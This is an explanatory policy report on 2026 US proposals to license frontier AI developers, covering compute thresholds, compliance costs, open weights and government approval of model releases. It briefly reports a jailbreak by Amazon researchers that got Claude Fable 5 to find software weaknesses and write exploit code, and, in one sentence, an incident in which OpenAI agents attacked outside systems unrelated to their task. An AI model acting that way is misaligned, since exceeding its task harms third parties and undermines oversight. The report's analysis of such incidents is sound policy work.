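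OpenAI published a blueprint for federal legislation on 2 June 2026. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined it provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under the blueprint, the most capable models would have to be evaluated before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government agency that succeeded the AI Safety Institute. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

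OpenAI's plan is therefore not a licence. Khan points out that the evaluation would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. The evaluation might still matter in court, because the blueprint would leave developers liable for severe harms, and a company that released a model after a damning evaluation would find it hard to defend itself. But the blueprint states liability only as a principle and leaves Congress to write the standard.

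OpenAI would also require published safety frameworks, reports on severe risks and a yearly outside audit. Federal law would then replace state laws on the same risks. Khan worries that Congress could quickly abolish the state laws while methods for measuring risks such as loss of control don't exist yet. She also doubts the blueprint's promise not to lock in the current industry, because the audits and evaluations could become a costly barrier for a start-up about to reach the frontier. The blueprint leaves open where the threshold lies and who pays.

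Eight days later, Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a different position, proposing that the government be able to block or reverse the release of a model that presented unacceptable risks. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and called for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders or a government agency would test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

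This was a change for Anthropic. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 the company feared that a law written too early would miss the real risks and impose pointless duties, so it asked mainly for transparency. He changed his mind because of evidence from the preceding months, above all the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. He added that later systems might resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than aircraft, and might then need stricter rules.

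The Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published with the essay, is less strict than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An aviation authority must certify a new aircraft type before it can carry passengers, but under the framework a developer would publish its own assessment of a new model and release the model without waiting for a certificate. An outside evaluator would regularly review the developer's risk reports. The agency could step in if the reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the assessments found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it had fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

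Even these powers are options for legislators to choose from. One version would make the agency go to court for every remedy. Another would let it act only on listed violations, not on its own judgement of the risk. Each would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked, but would also slow or limit their response if the evaluators had missed something. Fines would grow with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue.

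Anthropic's framework would cover companies that train models above 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Most start-ups would be exempt, which partly answers the complaint about barriers to entry, but so would some capable developers. An American company as small as MiniMax, a Chinese developer that came close to the leaders on a modest budget, would probably fall outside the rules, even if it published its model weights.

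### A bill that would license the auditors

In the same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The 269-page draft covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier models, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). It would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years. Developers would have had to report incidents to federal regulators, and each violation could have cost them up to $1 million a day, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

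Obernolte followed it in July with a bill on frontier AI alone, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill does contain licences, but they are for the organisations that check the developers. It would divide developers into three groups:

| Group | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
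| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; file a statement and pay a fee |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed organisation |

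Under the bill, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement on file. This is a registration requirement rather than a licence, because the statement covers only matters such as the company's address, owners and contact people, and the bill gives officials no grounds for rejecting a complete one. The fine for not complying is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is very little for a company that spends billions on compute.

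The bill's actual licence is for independent verification organisations, private bodies that would assess very large developers at least every six months. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue it. An applicant would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan for judging whether a developer's precautions are adequate, meaning that the expected benefits of its models outweigh their catastrophic risks. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the organisation's methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified proved too dangerous and it hadn't given adequate warning. The threat of revocation gives these organisations a reason to be strict with the developers that hire and pay them, but the bill also weakens that incentive by protecting the organisations from nearly all lawsuits.

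Under the FRONTIER Act, if an assessor finds a weakness, the developer must explain within 14 days what it intends to do, and the assessor then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The Act sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to respond but not for responding inadequately, though later regulations could make some corrections compulsory. If the danger is imminent, the assessor has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

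The Secretary could then suspend the training, release or internal use of the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and could come before a full technical assessment. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it for as long as the danger persisted. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The developer would need no permission until the Secretary acted, so a model could go on sale while officials were undecided, whereas a licensing system would keep it unreleased until they approved it.

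The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would limit the informal approvals the government began using in 2026.

The company tests require revenue as well as spending, so a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue would avoid both the yearly audit and the licensed assessors. Anthropic's framework would cover it, because a company can qualify by spending alone. Officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If better methods allowed developers to train dangerous models with less compute, as Anthropic expects may happen, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

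The bill does not limit the number of developers or verification organisations. But few organisations have both the expertise to assess a frontier developer and independence from the industry, so the bill could in practice limit the number of assessors. It requires the government to study each year how many assessors there are and what keeps others out. Assessments would become compulsory only a year after the first organisation with the capacity to do them received its licence.

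### Permission to train

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that AI was now helping to build its successors so effectively that safety work couldn't keep up. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed three steps. Companies would first give evaluators access like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The plan didn't require licences, though the limits could have had a similar effect if governments had enforced them.

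*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, came much closer to licensing than the first part. It set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on AI systems improving their successors, and pacing of the frontier. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models. The government could block a frontier model's training, internal use or release, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) called the combination "something close to a license to train".

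The essay also proposes a waiting period during which a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. The period would initially last 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it. To pace progress beyond that, Amodei would rather block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards than cap the compute that companies use for research. He doesn't name a maximum number of developers.

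In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) supports the power to block because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work. But he expects bitter disputes over its use, since nobody can yet reliably measure how dangerous a model is. This is even harder for a training licence, because officials have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet.

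Lifland would therefore rather cap the compute used for AI research, which is easier to define. His group's modelling suggests a 60 to 90 day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He considers that delay useful but far too short, and he doubts a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small without an agreement with China. The two-month estimate is very uncertain and assumes the rule would apply to every small improvement from January 2027. Amodei's proposed rule would cover only significantly more capable models, so it would presumably achieve less.

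### The proposals compared

By December 2026 Congress had enacted none of these proposals. Another pending bill, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their frontier models, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, which would still need the president's signature.

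The states have not introduced licences of their own. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while more modest ones that followed existing industry practice had become law. California, New York and Illinois now have such laws, which deal mainly with transparency and incident reports.

The table leaves out the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan and the Carnegie paper, which proposes no licence. None of the proposals in the table specifies a number of developers.

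| Proposal | Who would decide | What they could refuse or stop | Threshold | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | New agency | Development | Capability or compute, no figure | Loss of licence |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Not specified | Deployment, perhaps development | Not specified | Not specified |
| Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, September 2023 | Independent body | Development of advanced or high-risk models | No figure | Not specified |
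| ControlAI | Independent commission | Training, computing capacity, applications | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for data centres | Shutdown; no fines named |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Department of Energy | Deployment without taking part in tests | 10²⁶ FLOP | At least $1 million a day |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | CAISI | Nothing | Not specified | Liability for severe harm |
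| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | An agency, perhaps through the courts | Deployment after a violation | 10²⁵ FLOP plus company size | Fines scaled to revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Commerce Department | Assessors' licences; any use of a model in an emergency | 10²⁶ FLOP; company size for some duties | Up to $10 million a day |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Qualified agency | Training, internal use and release | Capability, no figure | Not specified |

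In 2023 the best-known advocate of licensing was OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, while Anthropic preferred transparency. By late 2026 the two companies had nearly swapped positions. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants an agency that can stop a training run. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay on the same day as Amodei's, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but Parekh notes that they gave the government no part in enforcing those limits.

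In Congress, the senators who had wanted to license developers moved to compulsory testing, and the leading House bill would license only the assessors. The companies' requests have also become harder to recognise as licensing from their wording. Altman explicitly asked for a licence in 2023. Amodei's November plan would give officials more power over training than the Blumenthal-Hawley framework specified, although its main proposal is a power to block.

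## How licence rules limit the number of developers

A licensing law affects how many developers there are even if it sets no maximum. The number depends on who needs a licence, how much it costs to keep one, and whether developers that publish their models' weights can meet the conditions.

### Quotas

The most direct method is a quota, which caps the number of licences. Governments have issued telecommunications licences this way, but no country has yet done so for frontier AI.

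A quota requires the law to define both a frontier model and a developer. Companies without a licence have to know what they may still train, so the law must define a frontier model, most likely with a compute threshold. Defining a developer is harder when companies are partners. Microsoft, for example, trains its own models and has also supplied OpenAI with computing power. The two would share a licence if the law counted partners as one developer, but counting partners separately could let one rich investor own a large part of every licensee.

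A quota sets a maximum and no minimum. If one of four licensees buys another, three developers remain until officials issue the spare licence.

### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold determines how many developers have to apply for a licence, but it doesn't limit how many developers there are. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and another 22 that might have. Twelve companies had made the 33, including the Saudi oil company Aramco and France's Mistral, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10²⁶, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative. Epoch AI inferred many of its figures from benchmark scores, a method whose estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

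Later counts are less reliable because developers disclose less. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's 10²⁵ threshold within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to changing the threshold.

Two forecasts from 2025 suggest how fast the numbers could grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected the world's total AI compute and divided it among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. Epoch AI made a similar projection with low, middle and high scenarios. In the table, the rows for 2028 show Kumar and Manning's 90 per cent intervals, and the other rows show Epoch AI's scenarios.

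| Models released above the threshold | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP, by the end of 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, by the start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, by the end of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

These are counts of models, and a licensing authority would also want to know how many developers to expect. The twelve companies on Epoch AI's list averaged 2.75 models each. At that ratio, 81 models would belong to about 30 developers. The number would probably be lower, since the established companies keep releasing new models, but it could easily exceed the handful that legislators tend to have in mind.

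The number of developers that can work at the largest scale depends heavily on how concentrated training becomes. Kumar and Manning point out that if the largest run takes half of all the compute used for training in a year, at most two developers can work at that scale. If it takes 5 per cent, up to twenty can. Their forecast allows for any share between 5 per cent and half.

A legislature could keep the licensing workload steady by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. If only models within a factor of ten of that run needed a licence, Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies 14 to 16 new licensable models a year through 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. The drawback is that the threshold would rise with the leading developers' spending, so a model that needed a licence in 2026 might not need one in 2028, even if it had become no safer.

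A threshold can also mark the start of a ban, above which no developer may lawfully train a model, however many licences the authority issues below it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which give figures. The strictest would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a level that all 33 models on Epoch AI's list exceeded. Two others would require licences or monitoring above 10²⁵ FLOP and prohibit training above 10²⁷, about twice the compute used to train Grok 4.

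### The cost of compliance

Some licence conditions cost about the same for a small developer as for a large one. An inspection team or a set of safety tests doesn't become ten times cheaper because the company is ten times smaller. The table compares three yearly costs with Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic's compute spending ($433 million in 2023 and, at the rate of the third quarter, close to $40 billion a year in 2026) and with MiniMax's $141 million for research compute. (MiniMax's figure leaves out the cost of serving customers, so the comparison is rough.)

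| Yearly cost of compliance | Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic, 2023 | MiniMax, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.0025% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| $10 million | 0.025% | 2.3% | 7% |
| $100 million | 0.25% | 23% | 71% |

The costs in the table are hypothetical, because nobody has yet had to run a frontier developer under a licence.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects compliance to be a small part of the cost of development, because a compute threshold covers only companies rich enough to cross it. That is right for the leaders, but if the threshold stays fixed, compliance will become a larger share of the cost of crossing it. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $225 million by the method used earlier for Grok 4. Between 2006 and 2021 the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023),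 in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. If that continues, the same run will cost about $56 million in four years, and a $10 million compliance bill will go from 4 per cent of the cost of the run to 18 per cent. Belfield assumes that the threshold will rise so that it covers only a few systems, which would avoid the problem.

A textbook model of competition, named after the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, shows how a fixed cost turns into a number of companies. Identical companies compete by choosing how much to sell. If a monopolist would earn M a year before fixed costs, each of N companies earns 4M ÷ (N + 1)². Companies keep entering while this covers their fixed cost, F, so N is the largest whole number that satisfies

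N ≤ 2 × √(M ÷ F) − 1

Suppose M is $25 billion and it costs $3 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market has room for four developers. An extra $100 million for compliance doesn't change that number, because the fourth developer leaves only if the extra cost exceeds $1 billion. In a cheaper market just behind the frontier, where M is $2.5 billion and the fixed cost is $150 million, there is room for seven developers, and the same $100 million reduces them to five. Real AI companies aren't identical, and investors will fund losses for years, but a compliance cost that is too small to matter among the leaders can still remove some of the companies trying to catch them.

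Waiting for approval also costs developers money. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval system modelled on the certification of aircraft. Before training, a developer would have to describe the model, predict how its capabilities will develop and show that its security works. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The developer would then run the experiments and wait for a decision. A company with older models on sale has income while it waits and past results on which to base its predictions, while a start-up with one model has neither. *Certified Safe* lists the burden on innovation as one of the five main challenges for such a system.

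Some licence conditions are hard to meet however much a developer spends. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of security for AI developers. Belfield reported in September 2024 that no company had reached the third, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. If a law had required that level at the time, no company would have qualified for a licence. For the two highest levels, which are meant to stop hostile governments, companies may need help from their own country's intelligence agencies. If licences required that help and an agency had time to assist only three companies, only those three could qualify, even if no rule set that limit.

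### Conditions an open-weight developer cannot meet

ControlAI's training licence would require a plan for shutting a model down, and *Certified Safe* would impose safety duties that continue after release. A developer can meet such conditions while it keeps the weights on its own servers, but not after publishing them. A requirement to guard the weights rules out publishing them.

Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* why a finished model is hard to contain. A model that needed 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of a few chips. A developer that deleted every copy it had might still be unable to prove this to another government.

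Open-weight developers can still meet a licence's pre-publication requirements, such as testing the model and protecting it during training, but the tests have to cover what other people could turn the model into. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Licensing decisions therefore can't give much weight to safeguards that can be removed with so little compute.

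The threshold determines how many open-weight developers have this problem. An early version of Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* covered 81 models above 10²³ FLOP. Almost half had downloadable weights, but most of those were below 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's later list of 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP includes none from DeepSeek. A licence tied to the 10²⁵ threshold in mid-2025 could therefore have missed DeepSeek, the best-known open-weight developer in China, while covering Meta, whose open Llama 3.1 405B was on the list.

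Whether governments should exclude open weights depends on how much danger those weights add. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that this danger should be measured against what people could already do with closed models or a search engine. It found the existing research insufficient to establish the added risk for most kinds of misuse. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, reached a similar view and advised the government not to restrict open weights yet, but to monitor them and be ready to act.

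Both judgements concerned much weaker models than those of 2026. The disagreement now is about what would happen if an open model gained a dangerous ability a year or less after a closed one. Barnett thinks governments should prevent the training of any model that could cause a catastrophe, because its release would be almost impossible to reverse. This argument does not establish how likely the catastrophe is. Pilz and colleagues note that leading developers' better models can help defenders find weaknesses in software before attackers do. A short delay might therefore be enough to deal with hacking. It would help less in biology, where even a very good model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a worse one.

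Companies that publish their weights now could survive a ban on publishing them. Meta, for example, could apply for a licence as a closed developer. A smaller company might struggle, because it would need enough hardware to serve all its customers itself. Businesses that build on other people's weights would lose their supply. This is one reason open-source advocates oppose licensing.

### Why a fixed threshold loosens

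Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training compute. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of this. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the biggest spenders stay ahead. Both happened with image recognition. Training a model to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, but by then frontier developers were no longer interested in that level of accuracy.

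For a licensing law, the access effect means that dangerous capabilities slip below a fixed threshold. Suppose a certain capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and that is where the law sets the threshold. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed falls to a tenth after

log 10 ÷ log g years

With g = 3, this comes to 2.1 years, after which a developer could reach the same capability with 10²⁵ FLOP and no licence. If the price of computing also halves every two years, a capability that cost $225 million to reach at the start would cost about $12 million after two years.

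The newest estimates of g are mostly higher than 3 and very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach each level of capability falls, which is close to what a licensing authority would want to know. An older estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), based on 231 language models up to 2023, works out at about 2.7.

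| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP does the work of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 years |
| 2.7× | 2.3 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years |
| 10× | 1 year |
| 50× | 7 months |
| 60× | just under 7 months |

The estimates Epoch AI found in the literature range from 1.1 to 300, because researchers know the training compute of few recent models and because a model can do well on benchmarks without being equally good at real work. Epoch AI also suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. Some of that data comes from other models. In distillation, a small model is trained on a larger one's output. In an early case, the small model kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the compute. A developer that distils a licensed competitor's model could therefore stay far below the threshold.

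Small developers may gain less than these rates imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the amount of compute a developer uses. One was the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the experiments, its advantage over the older design was 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this holds at larger scales, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would still allow more capable models over time, but it would take longer before somebody with a few chips could train a dangerous one. The evidence is shaky, though, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the conclusions extend to 10²³.

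Epoch AI finds that the price of running a finished model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that better algorithms alone cut the cost by a factor of about 3.2 a year for open-weight models. Lower running costs let more people use an existing model, and let a developer improve its answers by giving it longer to work on each one, but they don't help anyone train a model below the threshold. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the existing compute-threshold regimes base their duties on training compute, not on the compute used to run a model.

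A fixed threshold therefore creates two problems for a regulator. More developers cross it and need licences as budgets grow, and more can build something dangerous without crossing it as efficiency improves. Raising the threshold eases the first problem but worsens the second, and lowering it does the reverse. Barnett warns that if progress continues, a single consumer graphics card might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A licensing authority that kept lowering its threshold to keep up would have thousands of applicants long before then. Pilz and colleagues conclude that supervising the largest spenders addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time", since dangerous capabilities usually appear first in their models. Licensing those few companies therefore gives everyone else some time to prepare.

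### Approval without scarcity in China

China shows that a government can require approval for AI services without keeping their number small. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete an official filing. Officials test a service and can withhold the filing, so the filing works much like a licence. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed it, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

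The total grew from 64 at the end of 2023 to 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025) in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported a total of 748 by the end of 2025. Another 497 services joined in the next ten months.

*Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a provider has to file its algorithm with the central administration and, separately, its generative AI service with the provincial office. An application that calls a model already on the list needs only a local registration, and there were 955 such registrations by the end of October.

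The number is high because many companies can meet the conditions, which deal largely with the content a service produces. Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, quotes the requirement to uphold "core socialist values" and the ban on inciting subversion. Training a model to avoid forbidden subjects costs far less than protecting its weights from a foreign intelligence service. The Chinese figure counts services, including many small ones, so it doesn't show that China has 1,245 developers near the frontier. But it does show that knowing approval is required doesn't help much in predicting how many companies will get it.

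Zhang opposes licences for chatbots, arguing that competition between sources of information corrects much of the harmful or false content. That may be a good objection to China's rules, but it is weaker against a licence meant to prevent the theft of model weights or a biological attack, because a better rival product wouldn't undo the damage.

### Developers abroad and rented computing power

A national licensing law does not cover models that foreign companies train and offer only abroad. For other models, coverage depends on whether the law applies according to where the model is trained, where the company is based or where the model is sold. The table shows how an American law of each type would apply.

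| Case | Place of training | Home country | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company trains in a rented data centre abroad and sells at home | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Chinese company trains in a rented American data centre and sells in China | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Chinese company trains in China and sells access to Americans | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
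| Chinese company trains in China and publishes the weights | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if publication counts as supply |

The EU's AI Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the providers are based, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. This gives a foreign company a reason to comply if it wants European customers, but it does much less about weights the company has already published.

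A developer that rents computing power can easily change where it trains. At the speed assumed for Grok 4, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 52,000 H100 chips for 90 days. A developer that can't get a licence at home could look for a cloud provider abroad with that many spare chips. For now, the provider would often be an American company even abroad. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent early in 2024, according to Epoch AI.

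This is why Belfield would put some of the duties on the owners of data centres. These owners would report large computing jobs, including those for foreign customers, and only developers that accepted oversight could assemble enough advanced chips for a frontier run. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run.

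Such checks would miss smuggled chips and data centres in countries that refuse to take part. They would also miss a training run spread over many small sites, if methods for training that way improve enough. Barnett considers tracking feasible today because most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, but expects chips to spread. Better algorithms make these gaps more serious. If efficiency triples every year, the training run that needs 52,000 chips now will need 5,200 in a little over two years, and far more data centre owners will be able to supply them.

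## Approval of model releases by the US government in 2026

In 2026 the US government began deciding when American companies could release some of their most capable models, and to whom. Congress had not passed a licensing law. Officials first used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive from the United States, and then made requests that were risky for companies to refuse.

### Executive Order 14409

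Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Because the model was so good at hacking, the company gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing software. Anthropic made that decision itself, but the model's abilities prompted the administration to plan its own system, according to the Center for American Progress. Some officials publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs, as Tech Policy Press reported. Trump disliked an early draft and cancelled a signing ceremony planned for 21 May. He told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China, according to PBS.

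The president signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified test of how well AI models can hack, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models are above the threshold.

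The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether an unfinished model was covered, give the government access to it, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who would get it early. The government would have the model for up to 30 days before those partners did. The order doesn't limit how long the partners could then have it before everyone else.

Section 3(c) of the order states that the section does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer doesn't restrict officials' powers under other laws, and officials used one of those powers ten days later.

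### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of Glasswing partners could use it. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

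Amazon's report reached the government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

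Anthropic and the administration disagree about what led to the export controls. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blames the company's response to the problem and says its dealings with the administration had created a lack of trust.

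Officials gave no details of their concern in the directive, so most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models found the same weaknesses as Fable, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. The tested models included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic was defending its own product, but its claims are specific enough that other researchers could check them if they had Amazon's report. If these claims are right, attackers lost very little capability when Fable was withdrawn.

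Anthropic also objected to the standard that the directive implied. No developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so recalling models over any narrow jailbreak would leave almost none on sale. As an alternative, the company began drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave attackers abilities they couldn't get from existing tools, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use or was easy to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored very low on the first criterion.

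The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day after a 19-day absence. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. Researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested the safeguards.

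Anthropic announced four commitments at the same time. It would give government testers earlier access to important models, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary standard for the industry. It did not describe the commitments as conditions for lifting the controls. The Miami Herald quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", wording that would suit a licensing authority.

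### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month. It thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect officials to approve customers one by one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

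The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies, each of which the government had approved, according to Axios. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which does not imply that officials had to consent. OpenAI cooperated because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks, but it argued that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from the people defending computer systems, among others.

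OpenAI judged the model to be below its own "critical" threshold for hacking. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not build a complete working attack by itself.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, and said it had the government's go-ahead. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told CNBC there had been a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

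### The unpublished framework and the September accord

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It wouldn't disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The companies at a White House meeting that week accepted the framework. People briefed on the meetings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". The framework leaves out open models.

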